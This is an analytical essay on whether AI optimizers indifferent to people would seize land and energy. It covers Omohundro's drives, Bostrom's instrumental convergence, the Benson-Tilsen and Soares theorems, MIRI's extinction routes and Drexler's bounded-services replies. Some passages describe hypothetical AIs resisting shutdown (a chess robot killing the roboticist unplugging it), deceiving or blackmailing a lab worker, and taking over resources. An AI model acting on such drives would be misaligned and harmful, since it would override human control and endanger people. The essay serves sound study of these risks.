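# Resource acquisition and environmental transformation by optimizers indifferent to people

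## What it means for an optimizer to be indifferent to people, or ignorant of them

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence often worry about systems that would harm people without being hostile to them. Such a system would use up land, energy or raw materials in pursuit of some goal, and people would lose what they need to live because nothing in the goal counted in their favour. The best-known statement of this worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he wrote that an AI would have no feelings about you, yet "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

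In context, Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than the sentence suggests on its own. He had already supposed that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things by placing individual atoms, and that it can rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He wrote that rearrangement on that scale kills us unless the AI chooses among the possible arrangements partly by their effects on living things and people. So his claim is that a lack of concern for people is enough to kill us if an AI has that much power over matter and a goal that more matter would help it achieve.

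The sentence leaves out how an AI would get such power. In one route Yudkowsky sketched just before it, the AI solves protein folding, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, gets somebody to mix the vials that arrive, and uses the resulting crude molecular machinery to build better machinery. He guessed that this would take about a week, and added that the scenario was only something he had thought of. The AI would have to pay, blackmail or fool the person who mixes the vials, which requires knowing a good deal about people.

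Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms also leaves out motive, since "can use" describes a capability. He knew that a capability doesn't establish a motive. Earlier in the chapter he named the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the inference that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. One of his examples of the fallacy is the argument that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, which assumes, without stating it, that the AI would decide to do so. Getting from "can" to "will" requires a further argument that extra matter and energy are useful for very many goals. The standard versions of that argument come from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

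Yudkowsky's later wordings put less weight on the atoms in human bodies. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that human survival takes scarce resources and that AIs may have other uses for them, giving the example of an AI that harvests all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. Some years later, Yudkowsky sent the economist Bryan Caplan a list of premises and asked which of them he denied. One premise, which Caplan (2016) quoted in his reply, was that leaving you alive is an opportunity cost to a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. By leaving you alive, it forgoes the paperclips it could have made from you. This wording is more exact because it measures the machine's loss in paperclips, and it leaves open whether that loss is large or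 tiny.

### A machine that supplies cheap power

Suppose a government asks an AI system to design and run the cheapest possible power supply that gives a region one gigawatt, day and night, for thirty years. The system is an optimizer, which means it searches for the actions or designs that score highest on some objective, in this case low total cost.

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky used the broader notion of an "optimization process", which hits small targets in large spaces of possibilities. Natural selection is one, though it has no mind. His example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The government is in the same position with its power supply. Its engineers can expect the answer to be cheap, but they cannot say beforehand whether the system will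 settle on reactors, dams or solar panels, and they would hardly need the search if they could. They also cannot predict how the answer will affect all the things the objective leaves out.

Low cost is the system's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Buying land, securing fuel and keeping its own computers running are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help. Its world model predicts what follows from its actions, such as how much water a river will carry in August or how fast a turbine blade will wear out. Its action space is the set of things it can do. If it only designed the supply, it could print drawings and lists of parts. The government in this example has asked it to run the supply too, so it can also open sluices, place orders and send out machines.

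Indifference to people is a property of the objective. Write an outcome as a pair (c, h), where c is the total cost and h is everything that happens to people. The score is

U(c, h) = −c

and so U(c, h) = U(c, h′) for any two fates h and h′. The system gives the same score whatever happens to people, provided the cost stays the same.

An optimizer's indifference to people would be neutral only if it always chose between plans of equal cost. Suppose a solar field would cost 2.00 billion dollars in an inhabited valley and 2.01 billion in an empty desert, because the desert needs a longer transmission line. The fate of the valley's residents doesn't affect either plan's score, so the system builds in the valley to save half a percent. If its objective gave the residents even modest weight, it would build in the desert. In an ordinary economy, the price of the valley would include the price of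 its houses, so a cost objective would protect the residents to that extent, for as long as the system has to pay. An indifferent system may also protect people who are useful to it. If it needs technicians to repair its turbines, it has an instrumental reason to keep them alive and tolerably content until something cheaper can do the repairs.

An optimizer is ignorant of people if its world model has no representation of them, and so it cannot predict anything about them, whereas an indifferent optimizer may predict them in great detail. An ignorant optimizer can also learn. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who somehow built a general AI before Copernicus, and pointed out that the AI could have used evidence to correct the mistaken belief, inherited from its makers, that the Sun circles the Earth. The power system might discover people in the same way, perhaps first as an unexplained rise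 in demand every evening or as a cause of cut cables. The discovery would improve its predictions but would not add a term for people to its objective.

### What the model contains

Writers on the subject often describe an AI that doesn't care about humans without saying what it knows about them. They might mean any of at least three kinds of system, and the arguments about resources apply more strongly to some than to others.

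If the power system has a full model of the region, including its residents, but the same objective, it predicts that people in the valley will object to a dam, go to court and perhaps get its funding withdrawn, and it plans around them as it plans around the weather. Yudkowsky's AI, which pays or deceives an accomplice, is such a system, and Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments apply most directly to this case. So does the reply that sparing people would take very few resources and would therefore probably happen, because a system has to represent people before it can spare them on purpose. Experiments on language models also mostly involve systems that know about people, since a model that learned from human writing has learned about humans, but that knowledge doesn't establish whether the model gives them any weight.

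An optimizer ignorant of people might have a model that represents terrain, rainfall, sunlight, ore and machinery, but no people. A town appears in its maps as uneven ground containing a lot of concrete and copper. Such a system could flood the valley without predicting any deaths. It also could not foresee the lawsuit or the saboteur, which makes it easier to stop. The question of how much an optimizer must know about society before it can take resources on a large scale is about this kind of system. The proposal to penalize side effects also applies to it, in the hope that it would leave the valley roughly as it found it even though nobody has told it that anyone lives there. The danger from lost habitat arises here too, because a flooded valley is uninhabitable whether or not the system has any use for human bodies.

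A third version of the power system has a model that contains no places. Its input is a table of components with their prices and a curve of the load to be met, and its output is a list of components. It measures "cheap" by adding up prices from the table. This system cannot represent land, so it cannot plan to get more, and the view that narrow optimizers do not seek resources is most plausible in this case. It is disputed whether an agent's incentive to gain resources can extend beyond the world it models, and whether a system that only produces outputs could acquire anything through the people who act on them. The second question also applies to systems that learn from science and engineering data alone. Even if the system has no such incentive, somebody may build what is on the list, and a bad design can still hurt them.

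The mathematical theorems about power-seeking do not distinguish between these cases. They concern agents that choose among abstract states, with no reference to people or land. Their implications for the valley depend on whether those states include it.

Real systems will not divide neatly into the indifferent and the ignorant. The load curve in the last example peaks in the evening because people come home and cook, and every price in the table reflects somebody's wages. A capable enough system might infer quite a lot about people from such data.

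### Why anyone would want an AI that knows nothing of people

Some safety researchers have proposed keeping AI systems ignorant of people as a precaution. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, published in February 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind and a research fellow at MIRI, called for more work on advanced AI that does without "human models", meaning models of human preferences and of human thought and behaviour more generally. They observed that most practical safety work took the opposite approach. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers were trying to have systems learn them from what people say, do and approve of.

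Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of the people checking it. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city, and the design looks good to the people who inspect it. If the AI has no model of those people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If it has such a model, its search may have found a design that suits the inspectors' judgement but not the city, and the inspectors have only that judgement to tell the difference. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of the material, so that a higher mark shows less about what the student knows.

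Kumar and Garrabrant also considered bugs. They imagined developers who intend a limited, well-specified task but mistakenly build a system that optimizes an objective without limit. They would rather that objective were puzzle solving than anything connected to human preferences, and their toy example of a bug is a flipped sign in the objective. OpenAI's researchers had a small accident of this type in 2019, while tuning the language model GPT-2 to write text that human raters liked. A change to the code flipped the signs of the reward and a penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon produced nothing else. A reward that contained no information about human dislikes could not have failed in this way.

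Kumar and Garrabrant added that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to manipulate them, and that an AI that accurately values what we value gives other parties something to threaten. They also worried that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer and, less confidently, that human models might give rise to agent-like subsystems with their own aims. They concluded that the very worst outcomes of bugs "depend on the information in human models". A machine without this information may kill people, but it cannot work out what they would find worst.

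Kumar and Garrabrant were comparing dangers, not presenting ignorance as safe. They set aside the size of the risk that bugs would cause a catastrophe ("whatever the risk") and ranked the catastrophes. Their post doesn't mention paperclips or extinction, but a commenter defended the ranking by comparing an arbitrarily powerful paperclip maximizer with an equally powerful maximizer of something like happiness. The commenter wrote that the paperclip maximizer's ordinary failures would tend to look like human extinction, while many of the happiness maximizer's failures might look like torture, because it would be working on human brains and not just removing people from its path. Another participant doubted that the paperclip maximizer was the lesser danger, since it would have no scruples about making threats.

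Both of them had slipped from discussing ignorant systems to discussing indifferent ones. A machine that makes threats has a model of whoever it is threatening, so their paperclip maximizer models people but gives them no weight. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on a different kind of system. The admission about extinction applies to an ignorant system only if such a system could still take enough land and energy to matter.

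Kumar and Garrabrant also had doubts about the proposal, mainly about its usefulness, because without a model of people it is hard to specify a task that people would want done, and hard to see how a solution would lead to a better future. They gave theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as two examples of tasks that might be specified independently of people. A theorem prover can work without representing land or energy. Atomically precise manufacturing is another name for the technology that Yudkowsky gave his AI before he wrote the sentence about atoms. A system that is good at it must model matter and energy very well, whatever it knows about people.

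## The case that indifference is enough to kill

A system that models matter and energy very well can gather them, but it also needs a reason to. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost every sufficiently advanced AI would have one, whatever goal its builders had given it. He defined "drives" as tendencies that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Among the drives he listed, a system will try to acquire resources, improve itself, keep its goals from being changed and protect itself from harm.

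Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. At a conference in 2008, another speaker ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. In his own ten-minute talk there, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro answered that chess machines could do harm too.

Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite its own software gains by doing so, because a faster algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. A rewrite that garbled its goals would do equally lasting damage, so the system has reason to state those goals exactly beforehand. Omohundro expected it to state them as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel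 without ending up anywhere better. A system that removes all such faults ends up maximizing expected utility. For almost any utility function, it can score higher with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work).

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) develops the chess robot example further. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Money would buy chess books and tutors, and more computing power would run its algorithms, so it has reason to rob banks and break into computers. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has reason to kill him, since it wins no games while it is off and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro lists trade, theft and murder as ways for such a system to get what others own. With no term for people in its utility function, the robot would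 choose among these methods by the resources each would use and bring in.

The claim about self-improvement is the weaker part of this. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, notes that he cited people who want to improve themselves as evidence, but plenty of intelligent people have no such wish and many reject high-powered careers. His argument therefore requires either that AIs differ from those people or that those people would change if they became superintelligent, and the assessment found no real evidence for either in the paper. But the argument about resources does not need self-improvement if the builders make the system a maximizer themselves, as the government did when it asked for the cheapest possible power supply.

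Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns, he observed, without having a drive to do so. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) restated the idea in terms of reasons. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things make success more likely across many different final goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be, to rebut the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to value people.

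Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire extensive resources even if it had no rivals. It would lack the social motives, such as status and influence, that largely drive people to accumulate wealth. But mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it had a use for, including faster computation, backups and defences. Acquiring more would also keep getting easier. Once the AI could build a probe that copies itself, one successful launch would be enough to acquire a large part of the observable universe. Even an AI that valued only what happens on its home planet would have reason to harvest resources elsewhere, which it could use to defend that planet and to run computers that work out how best to use the planet.

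His extreme case is an agent whose entire goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check raises its expected score by less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking uses up nothing it values and no other action has a higher expected score.

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with us for as long as this produces more decimals than destroying us would. He added in a footnote that human beings may be threats to such a system, and "they certainly constitute physical resources". But an agent that cannot easily acquire or convert resources may not find more of them worth the effort, and an agent that faces others of similar power has strategic reasons that he thought nobody yet understood.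 His prediction of unlimited acquisition therefore applies only to a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious opposition.

Bostrom's thesis also contains the inference that if something would help agents achieve their goals, they will pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this inference fails for most agents. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he wrote that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This is a good objection to a claim about agents in general, but it has much less force against a claim about indifferent agents, which lack those values.

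### Regions, resources and lunches

The argument was entirely verbal until Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put it into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to find out when an agent would leave part of the universe alone. Their model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for each region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the action the agent takes there.

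The agent also holds a stock of resources, which may include energy, matter, machines and techniques. At each step it puts some of the stock into the various regions and keeps the rest. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Gᵢ(R, a, s) is the set of resources the agent gets back when it puts the set R into region i, in state s, and takes action a. Halting requires no resources, so the agent can always take at least one action.

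Only the final state counts, and its utility is a sum over the regions:

U(s₁, …, sₙ) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the strategy with the highest total among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s′) for all states s and s′. This condition is similar to the one the power system in the valley met, but it covers everything in the region, including rocks and rivers, rather than only the fate of the residents.

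Benson-Tilsen and Soares then defined a few kinds of action:

- An action is null if it produces no new resources: Gᵢ(R, a, s) ⊆ R.
- An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least what it put in: Gᵢ(R, a, s) ⊇ R.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is not null.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

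Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy and later returns it. Their definition is stricter, because it requires every step to return what went in. The example fits only if building the panels and recovering the energy count as one long step.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy doesn't need in other regions. Theorem 1 shows that if an agent is indifferent to region i and has an optimal strategy compatible with a cheap lunch there, it also has an optimal strategy with a non-null action in region i. The proof adds the lunch to the original strategy. Nothing changes in the other regions, and the agent gives every state of region i the same score, so the total stays the same. This shows only that taking from the region would leave the agent no worse off by its own standard, and it might equally well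 take nothing.

Theorem 2 gives it a reason to take. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region i, and let u′ be a total it can reach there with the proceeds of a cheap lunch. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

u′ > u

then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. The resources only have to be of some use somewhere.

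Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about region i, up to a limit. Let Δuᵢ be the difference in utility between the best and the worst state of the region. If

u′ > u + Δuᵢ

then every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action there. The proof compares extremes. If the agent takes nothing, its total is at most u plus the region's best value. If it takes the lunch, its total is at least u′ plus the region's worst value. Under the inequality, taking wins even when it ruins the region completely.

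As a rough illustration, building in the valley saves the power system 10 million dollars, which is the value of u′ − u. If whatever happens to the valley changes the system's objective by less than 10 million dollars, the system builds there. With more concern than that, the system is no longer guaranteed to take something, but it still might. Theorem 3 therefore gives a lower bound on the concern needed to protect a region, and the amount actually needed may be higher.

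The theorems are also too weak to support the argument about extinction on their own. A single non-null action satisfies them, and in the valley that could be installing one solar panel on one hillside. So Benson-Tilsen and Soares used an example to show that the agent strips a region bare.

### Eight bits

In the Bit Universe, every region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. Zeros and ones are ordered and can each supply one unit of energy, which a disordered X cannot. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which yields a unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit to flip one bit in a region from 0 to 1 or back. At the end it scores wᵢ points for every 1 in region i, where wᵢ is the weight it gives that region.

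In one example, an agent starts with no energy and there are two regions of four bits each. Region v has weight 1 and begins as 0000. Region h has weight 0 and begins as 1011. People live in h and prefer it in that state.

If the agent stays out of h, it must get the energy to improve v from v itself. Twice, it burns one 0 to flip another, ending with X1X1 and a score of 2. If it burns two bits of h, it can flip two zeros in v with that energy, then burn the third zero to flip the fourth, for a score of 3. It can reach 1111 and a score of 4 only by burning all four bits of h, which leaves h as XXXX. The result would be the same if h had begun as 0000 or 1111, because every ordered bit yields the same energy.

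Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved the general version. If each region has m bits, the agent gives no weight to region h and some weight to every other region, and the other regions together contain at least m zeros, then every optimal strategy burns either all the bits in h or all but one. One bit can survive when the agent has no useful way left to spend the energy from burning it.

This result depends heavily on the condition about zeros. Suppose v begins as 1100. The agent then needs only two units of energy to make v perfect, so it can burn two bits of h and has no use for the other two. It might burn them anyway, since it loses nothing by doing so, but nothing in its utility function favours that. The near-total destruction of h comes from indifference combined with an energy demand that h alone can barely meet. Unlike an agent whose goal is complete, Bostrom's paperclip counter would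 find a use for the spare bits, because it can always check its count again.

Giving h some weight does not necessarily protect what its residents value. In the original example, u is 2, u′ is 4 and Δuₕ is 4wₕ, so by Theorem 3 the agent burns something in h whenever wₕ is below one half. At a weight of 0.1, it still burns all four bits. At a weight of 2, where it values h twice as highly as v, it burns two bits of v and spends one unit of that energy on turning the 0 in h into a 1. The people who liked 1011 lose it because h becomes 1111, even though the agent burns nothing there and all its actions in h are null.

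This second kind of loss matters because it includes the usual example of an indifferent AI, the paperclip maximizer. Such an agent is indifferent to people but not to the space they occupy, since a paperclip in somebody's kitchen counts as much as one on the Moon. In the model's sense, then, it isn't indifferent to any region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that the Bit Universe agent interferes with h whatever its weights are, either to use h as fuel or to rearrange it. They thought the rearranged version wouldn't suit us, because human preferences are too complicated and too independent of the agent's.

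Thorstad replied that the designers choose the weights, and saw no reason to expect them to give the human region a low one. With a high weight, the agent would move resources into that region, which is not obviously bad. The example with a weight of 2 partly answers this, because the residents get more of what the agent values and lose something they valued. But the agent values 1s because its designers chose to count them. Designers who could write down what the residents want could put that in the utility function instead. The toy model doesn't show whether real designers can do this.

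### Why more energy elsewhere doesn't help

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that an agent will strip the human region of resources if doing so yields more than it uses, however much the agent can gain elsewhere. They were replying to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. It may well be easier to cool computers in space, or to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. But suppose an agent can gain a net million units of energy from the asteroids and ten from the human region. If it can take both, it ends with 1,000,010. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that stripping the human region would yield a net gain, because the biosphere is rich in energy and people have already extracted a surplus from it with human tools.

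Abundant resources elsewhere would matter if taking resources from the human region meant giving something up. The model accounts for this with its compatibility requirement, under which a "cheap lunch" may use only resources that the plan for the other regions leaves idle. But the model's agent can act in every region at every step, with no limit on its attention, while a real system with a hundred construction robots would send them to the best site first. If the system could build more robots, it would probably just reach the human region later, and an AI built on Earth would find its first easily obtained resources on Earth.

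Whatever people do to protect themselves counts against seizure in the agent's comparison. Two other critics, J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, had argued that powerful AIs would behave well because cooperation would benefit them. In the model, the agent trades with people as long as it gains more from trade than from seizure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accepted that cooperation could be a reasonable expectation while an AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

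Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. He argued that such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less motive to try. Suppose it would get 60 units of what it values by cooperating, 100 by fighting and winning, and nothing by fighting and losing. It should then fight only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. An AI far stronger than humanity would not have these doubts, so the case for lethal indifference depends heavily on how strong the AI is.

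### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

The 2016 model starts with an agent that gives people no weight, but includes no reason why anybody would build one. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to provide one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Soares gave a short version in an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Developers adjust an enormous network until its outputs do well in training, rather than writing aims into it, and many different sets of aims could produce good outputs there. He compared this with the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to eat healthily and leads people with modern technology to eat Oreos. In his view, an AI that seems helpful in training may be pursuing something that only overlaps with helpfulness, and the difference would grow with its abilities. He said that if it doesn't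 care about us and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end. They say the book's title does not express complete certainty, and compare it to a warning to a friend who is about to drink poison, whom a brilliant doctor might conceivably save. *The Problem*, MIRI's position statement, reports that the institute's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

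MIRI describes three ways an AI indifferent to people could kill them. It could take the air, water, sunlight and food that people depend on and use them for other purposes. It could remove people because they might build a rival superintelligence with different goals. Or its factories could spread so fast that their waste and heat make the planet uninhabitable, even if it doesn't treat people as a threat. MIRI compares people to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without any ill will. Only the second route requires a system that can recognize people and predict what they might do, since the other two need only a system that has a use for the materials or the space.

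*Its Favorite Things*, another part of the supplement, names two central points in the replies to more hopeful views: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so usefulness won't protect us for long, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. MIRI also makes the first point with horses. Once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses, which have since depended on people's fondness for them.

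Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends more on their claim about small amounts of care than on their claim about efficiency, as Theorem 3 shows. Tipler's appeal to abundance fails for a wholly indifferent agent, because any net gain is enough reason for it to take the human region. If the agent cares slightly about people, the size of the gain matters. For an AI that can harvest a large part of the universe, the Earth is a minute share of the total, so a concern worth slightly more than that share could outweigh the gain from taking it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has based his reply to Soares on this point.

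### What the model assumes

The Bit Universe doesn't represent the inhabitants of h. The agent has to know which bits it can burn and what it gets for them, and it would act the same way if h were empty. So the argument about resources doesn't require an AI that understands people, even though most of Omohundro's examples, which involve banks, tutors and roboticists, do.

This is a little too convenient, because the agent also knows exactly how every region will respond to every action. The model includes no chance or error. If people in a real valley sabotage pumps, an agent with exact knowledge predicts the losses, perhaps merely as a tendency of pumps to fail near concrete. It has then modelled people's behaviour without having a concept of a person. An agent that simply didn't know about people would fail to predict the losses, and might expect an action to use few resources when it would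 actually use a great many. The theorems establish what is best for an agent that knows the facts, but don't cover how an ignorant agent would learn them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that exact maximization is just as unrealistic, because it assumes a more or less omniscient agent, while practical algorithms must rely on heuristics and approximations. They were still confident that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how, but they conceded that the model cannot show when a particular limited system would begin to do so.

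Benson-Tilsen and Soares also called the independence of regions "not entirely realistic", since real physics has no such boundaries. The assumption excludes some ways the agent could harm people and some ways people could resist it. Smoke and heat cannot cross between regions, so factories in one region cannot make the whole planet uninhabitable. People in h cannot reach other regions either, so they can at most destroy what the agent has sent into h. They cannot bomb its data centre next door or persuade a court to freeze its accounts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares noted that their agent also stands outside its environment, so they could represent its destruction only by adding special rules.

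The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the theorem is too specific to give Bostrom's thesis more than limited support. The theorem describes an agent allocating resources among discrete regions, under particular rules for how the regions change and what they produce, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney also objects that power-seeking theorems tend to assume an agent that adds up discounted rewards over time. That objection fits the later theorems on Markov decision processes better than this model, which scores only the final state. But this model has a similar restriction, because utility has to be a sum over regions. This excludes, for example, an agent that wants two regions to match.

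Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Thorstad agrees that they are unsurprising, and compares the agent's treatment of humanity to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. He means this as a criticism, because the broader argument about power-seeking is supposed to cover agents that do care about people. He accepts that an AI with no concern for humanity would not treat people well, but disputes that the theorems give any reason to expect such an AI.

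Tarsney uses a more general framework of decision trees and finds some truth in the convergence claim that power is useful for most goals. But he also finds that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, so the claim often predicts little. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the kind of agent that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

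## The case that narrow and bounded optimizers do not seek resources

However powerful an agent is, it has a reason to take more land and energy only if they would help it achieve its goal. Many of the tasks that people want done would benefit little from more of either. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular nanotechnology, based a long reply to Bostrom on this observation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepted the orthogonality thesis and used it against instrumental convergence. If intelligence doesn't dictate goals, a superintelligence can have the goal of translating one sentence, and extra land and energy would not help it do that.

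### Tasks and services

Bostrom's thesis concerns agents whose final goals lie in the future, and Drexler thought readers had missed how much this excludes. An agent with a long-term goal has reasons to keep existing, preserve its goal and acquire resources it can use later. None of these reasons applies to Google's translation system, which "has no goal beyond translating a given sentence", and none would apply even if its translations became superhumanly good.

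Drexler also argued that optimization can work against Omohundro's drives. A system that stopped mid-translation to gather more computers would waste time and electricity. In his view, developers who train a system to do a limited task quickly and cheaply therefore train it to avoid such detours, and with enough pressure they can train away even the modelling and planning that detours require.

So far this shows only that a very capable system could have bounded goals. People might still build systems with unbounded ones. Drexler thought they would have little need to, because practical tasks have limits, since whoever orders the work wants it done without undue cost or delay. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI told to cure cancer, which might kidnap test subjects or spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. In Drexler's model, no single system has to be given that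 whole job. One system could propose compounds and another could predict which are toxic, and each would stop when it had handed over its results.

Drexler called such systems services. A service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, according to a definition on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate. Developing a new service is also a service, so the collection could eventually do nearly anything people asked for without containing an agent that makes long-term plans. In the earlier example, one service could survey sites for the government's power supply, another could design a plant for each site, and officials would choose between the valley and the desert.

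Drexler conceded that the collection as a whole would still tend to gather resources. He called this a tropism, the biological term for movement like a plant's growth towards light. Today's economy has the same tendency, since firms acquire resources by selling services or through what he called "disservices such as theft or fraud". He is right that an economy is not an agent with a will, and his argument removes the machine's own motive for taking a valley. But customers who want electricity still have a motive to flood it, and the residents would still lose their homes.

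He also did not think that every system would be bounded. He described one with full access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall. So his claim is that some designs give a system a use for unlimited resources and others do not. Which limits make the difference has to be worked out case by case.

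### Goals that can be fully met

Suppose the government stops asking for the cheapest possible supply and sets a target. The system scores 1 if the region has its gigawatt at every hour for thirty years, and 0 otherwise. If the supply were certain, more land could not raise the score, just as the Bit Universe agent had no use for more energy once all the bits it cared about were 1s.

Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the agent will never be certain that it has met its goal. He called the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for a goal that sounded modest. A small example is his agent that keeps checking its count of 32 paperclips.

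The power system shows how the arithmetic works. Say that a single plant has a 1 in 100 chance of failing at some point, and that each backup plant cuts the remaining chance of a blackout to a tenth. With n backups the expected score is

E(n) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

The expected score E(n) is 0.99 with no backups, 0.999 with one and 0.9999 with two. The first backup adds 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that maximizes E(n) and gives no weight to anything else always has a reason to build one more backup plant.

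Now suppose each backup lowers the score by a fixed amount k, which represents its cost. At k = 0.0005 the agent builds two backups and stops, because a third would raise the score by less than k. Without this deduction, the ceiling on the score would not stop the agent. For an agent that can take land without paying for it, k is close to zero.

Rounding would stop some real systems sooner. An ordinary 64-bit number cannot distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1, so a system that stored its expected score in that form would register no gain from a sixteenth backup. This is an unreliable limit, because a system that stored the chance of failure instead could distinguish 10⁻¹⁷ from 10⁻¹⁸. The formula also assumes that the backups fail independently. Real backups share causes of failure, such as a drought that empties every reservoir, so adding more would soon stop helping much. The agent would then have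 more reason to work on those shared causes, which might include people who cut cables.

An obvious repair is to build a system that settles for "good enough" by accepting the first plan it finds with an expected score of at least 0.95. A single plant scores 0.99, so the system is under no pressure to add a sixteenth backup. But the threshold rules out only plans that are too unreliable. "Write a program that maximizes the chance of an unbroken supply, and let it run" would also pass if such a program would probably work, and the system would be indifferent between that plan and the single plant.

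Which plan the system picks depends on the order of its search. If it starts with small power stations, it will build a small power station. If it starts with plans that are short to write down, it may reach the plan to build a maximizer early, because that plan fits in one sentence and a dam requires many drawings. Designers can control the search order or forbid plans that create new optimizers. Either measure might work, but the valley would then be spared flooding because of that measure, not because the system's goal was limited.

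### Short horizons, fixed budgets and narrow domains

Gathering resources is usually an investment, with the cost at the start and the return later. A system that counts only the near future has no use for a return that comes too late. Suppose it could set up a yard of digging machines for 100 units of energy, and that after ten days of preparation the yard would bring in 5 units a day. Over a horizon of H days its net gain is

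5(H − 10) − 100

which is positive only if H is more than 30. A system that plans a week ahead would leave the ground alone, however much coal was under it.

However, some resources quickly yield more than it takes to acquire them. Breaking into a data centre might take ten minutes and use one unit of resources. If the data centre then yields 5 units a day, a horizon of about five hours is enough to make the break-in worthwhile. Shortening the horizon therefore discourages a system from building things long before it discourages it from taking what people have already built. Some tasks also require a long horizon. A government could use a short-horizon system to schedule each day's output from its dams, but somebody has to think about whether the concrete will hold in year thirty.

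A fixed computation budget works differently. If a system has one hour on one machine to design a power station, planning how to buy more machines leaves it less time to design turbines, so a search that uses the hour well will ignore such plans. Drexler's point about waste applies fully here.

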